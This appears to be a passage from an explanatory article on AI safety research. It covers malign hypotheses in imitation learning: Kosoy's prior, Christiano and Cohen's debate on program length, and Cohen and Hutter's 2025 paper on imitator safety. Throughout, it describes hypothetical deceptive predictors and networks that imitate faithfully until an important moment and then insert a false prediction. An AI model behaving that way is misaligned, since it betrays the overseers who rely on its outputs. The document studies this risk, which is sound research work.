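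In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano suspected that any limit tighter than one based on w alone would also have to do without realizability. He was fairly uncertain whether infra-Bayesianism, whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, would work for this. An imitator that acts on the lowest probabilities would have a further problem with such sets. If a hypothesis allows the probability of paying a claim to be anything from zero to one, the lowest probability of paying is zero and so is the lowest probability of refusing, so θ is one and the imitator asks every time.

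### A prior that charges every hypothesis for its location

In the same discussion, Kosoy proposed a prior meant to lower the malign-to-true ratio ε/δ, which limits the number of queries in her voting rule. She was concerned with a kind of malign hypothesis in which a short program simulates a universe where intelligent beings evolve. These beings might suspect that someone elsewhere is using a prior over all programs, and reproduce a demonstrator's record to make the program simulating them look plausible. They could then insert a false prediction at an important moment to serve their aims.

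An honest hypothesis that models the world must describe that world's physics and include what Kosoy calls bridge rules, which specify where in the world the data come from and how to read them off. These rules may take many bits, because nothing in physics singles out one particular person. The malign hypothesis can shorten them, because in it the beings choose the location by looking for a place where an attack would benefit them. Kosoy agreed that this could compress the bridge rules a great deal.

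Her prior generates hypotheses in four steps:

1. Draw a program at random, with shorter programs more likely.
2. Draw a whole number m from a distribution that often gives very large values.
3. Draw a random finite automaton with m states. This is a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between its states according to a fixed table.
4. Feed the program's output to the automaton and use the result as the hypothesis's prediction.

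The program supplies the physics, which may be short but slow to compute, and the automaton supplies the bridge rules, which may be long but are quick to apply. Every hypothesis gets a large automaton anyway, so a malign hypothesis gains little from needing shorter bridge rules. Kosoy thought it should be possible to prove that two agents with this prior, in the same universe and with roughly the same information, would reach similar conclusions.

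Christiano had tried something similar and found that giant universes were a problem. A very short program can run every possible program in turn. If the prior doesn't penalise complicated bridge rules, they can pick out the output of any one of those programs, and the prior no longer favours simple worlds.

Kosoy replied that the bridge rules do lower a program's probability. To pick out one program of n bits, the automaton needs on the order of n particular states. There are about m^n ways to place these among the m states of a random automaton. But each of them has two transitions, one for reading a zero and one for reading a one, and each transition has a one in m chance of being right. The probability of getting the necessary machine is therefore about m^n × m^-2n = m^-n. If n is 100 and m is a million, this is 10^-600, whereas the probability of drawing the 100-bit program directly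 is about 10^-30.

Under the same formula, honest bridge rules take many bits to specify. If locating the demonstrator requires picking out 1,000 particular states in an automaton with a million, that takes about 20,000 bits. Kosoy's prior therefore doesn't raise w, and it reduces the number of queries only under a rule, like her vote, that depends mainly on ε/δ.

Christiano worried about any attempt to write down the right prior, because bridge rules are only one of its likely faults and an attacker might exploit any gap that remains. He preferred to make the predictor as good at reasoning as the beings inside its hypotheses, so that it would notice any improvement on the prior that they could. Kosoy answered that most gaps are not exploitable. A biased prior favours universes that fit the bias, and beings who evolve in such universes will tend to share it. They will then aim at universes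 like their own instead of the real one. She therefore expected most biases to change ε and δ in similar ways.

She had also argued that if the laws of physics fitted a malign simulation unusually well, people would almost certainly be living in one, and AI risk would be a minor concern by comparison. Christiano replied that the simplest good predictor might first identify which parts of reality matter and then focus on those, but that this would be no reason to think reality works that way. Kosoy later marked her claim as wrong.

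### Whether a malign hypothesis has to be longer

Cohen thought that the true policy probably has the advantage even under an ordinary simplicity prior. A malign hypothesis has to compute what the demonstrator would do and also when and how to depart from it. The part that computes what the demonstrator would do is itself an honest hypothesis, and it should be shorter than the whole. His best guess was therefore that an honest hypothesis needs fewer bits than a malign one.

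Christiano objected that part of a program can be longer than the program itself. Suppose a direct simulation of the demonstrator takes a billion bits. A description of a person can be compressed, so a program of perhaps 900 million bits could generate that simulation and then run it. The simulation would be a subroutine of this program but 100 million bits longer than the program.

In this example, the shorter program still behaves exactly like the demonstrator, so it is also an honest description. To repair his argument, Cohen would need to show that an honest hypothesis can always use whatever trick a malign one uses to compress the demonstrator. Christiano considered this the crucial step. If it were sound, developers could use the shortest model and would need no other protection from malign hypotheses. Cohen said that this was his main view and he worked on the problem in case he was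 wrong.

Even a tiny relative difference in length could matter. Christiano found a gap of 100 bits unsurprising, and for models of a trillion bits that is only one part in ten billion. But if the malign model is 100 bits shorter, it is 2^100 times as likely, or about 10^30 times. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio at least that large. Cohen had pictured the difference as normally distributed noise. If the noise averaged zero with a standard deviation of only 100 bits, the malign model would be at least 100 bits shorter in about 16% of cases.

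Christiano added that if one malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the true policy, there must be around 2^100 malign hypotheses shorter than the policy, because anyone can pad the first with garbage bits. Cohen accepted this. But if the padding changes nothing, all the copies make the same false prediction at the same step, and a single query there removes them. The padding adds queries only if some of the extra bits affect the step at which the hypothesis goes wrong.

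Cohen also suggested that Christiano's view might lead to an endless regress. If some malign hypothesis usually outweighs the truth, then in a world where that hypothesis is the truth, another malign hypothesis should outweigh it, and so on. Christiano replied that the first malign hypothesis outweighs the truth by replacing a poor prior with a better one, and that there is no reason for this to happen again.

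### The case against the intelligent beings

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A program that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. The argument gives less reason to think that an imitator would not take control, because nobody has had the opportunity and so we have not seen what a person would do with it.

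The paper also answers six specific arguments for danger, including the one about intelligent beings, which it traces to a 2016 essay by Christiano. Cohen and Hutter compare three explanations of a record of human actions:

| Explanation | What it has to specify |
|---|---|
| Earth | How Earth works, and where on it the data come from |
| Direct sampling | What makes a world important and exploitable, which such world Earth is, and where on it the data come from |
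| Intelligent beings | Beings who choose to broadcast data from an important and exploitable world, which such world Earth is, and where on it the data come from |

Here, a world is exploitable if a false prediction could give the beings influence. Direct sampling gives the same data without any beings who might insert a false prediction. Cohen and Hutter claim that direct sampling is the simpler explanation. Intelligence alone would not lead beings to make such broadcasts. They would also have to accept a demanding plan with a very abstract benefit and no way to check whether it worked. And if the explanation with the beings were simpler, people should also believe it about their own lives.

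Both explanations include the bits needed to locate the data on Earth, so these bits cancel in the ratio, even if there are a million of them. Cohen and Hutter say that Christiano's essay goes wrong by treating these bits as an opportunity for the beings, who also have to pick the right location to broadcast.

They mention an earlier debate between Cohen and Christiano, in which Cohen tried to put numbers on the comparison. He estimated the following costs for the beings, beyond what both explanations share:

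| Requirement | Bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 |
| The program's output has not begun by then | 18 |
| They guess how to control that output | 40 |
| They decide to broadcast data from important worlds | 15 |
| They decide to insert a false prediction | 5 |

These add up to 96 bits, and Cohen estimated that a direct program would take about 30. The 66-bit difference would make the malign explanation about 10^20 times less likely, but his ranges were wide, and the one for the direct program alone ran from 18 to 100 bits. After hearing Christiano's objections, he lowered the 40 bits to 25, which left a gap of 51 bits.

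Christiano thought Cohen was comparing the wrong programs. An advanced civilisation could write its data in many places where a short program would find them, such as star-sized clumps of matter or the most energetic events in its universe. A program that searches for these signals might be simpler than one that recognises an important decision. Cohen doubted that the beings could choose their signals well, because they could not observe how anyone reads their universe's output. He tentatively estimated that the two search programs would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If the beings' only advantage were 15 bits, ε/δ would be about 33,000, and the corresponding queries in Kosoy's vote would take about a month at 1,000 a day.

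Nobody seems to have published a reply to the 2025 paper by October 2026. Cohen and Hutter write that Christiano had once seemed to accept their point about location, but that they struggled to get clarity on it in more recent conversation.

Cohen and Hutter also consider neural networks, which usually have no explicit prior. *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, a forum post on the same problem, counts the tendencies built into such networks as an implicit prior, alongside simplicity priors and versions that penalise running time. A deceptive network would need one part that computes what a human would do and another that decides whether to output it. During training the second part must always choose to output it, so a constant could replace that part. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect training to gradually remove it or put its parameters to better use. They do not consider the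 argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and is more complicated when the same parameters do both jobs. The argument also gives no value for ε/δ, which is needed to set the margin in Kosoy's vote.
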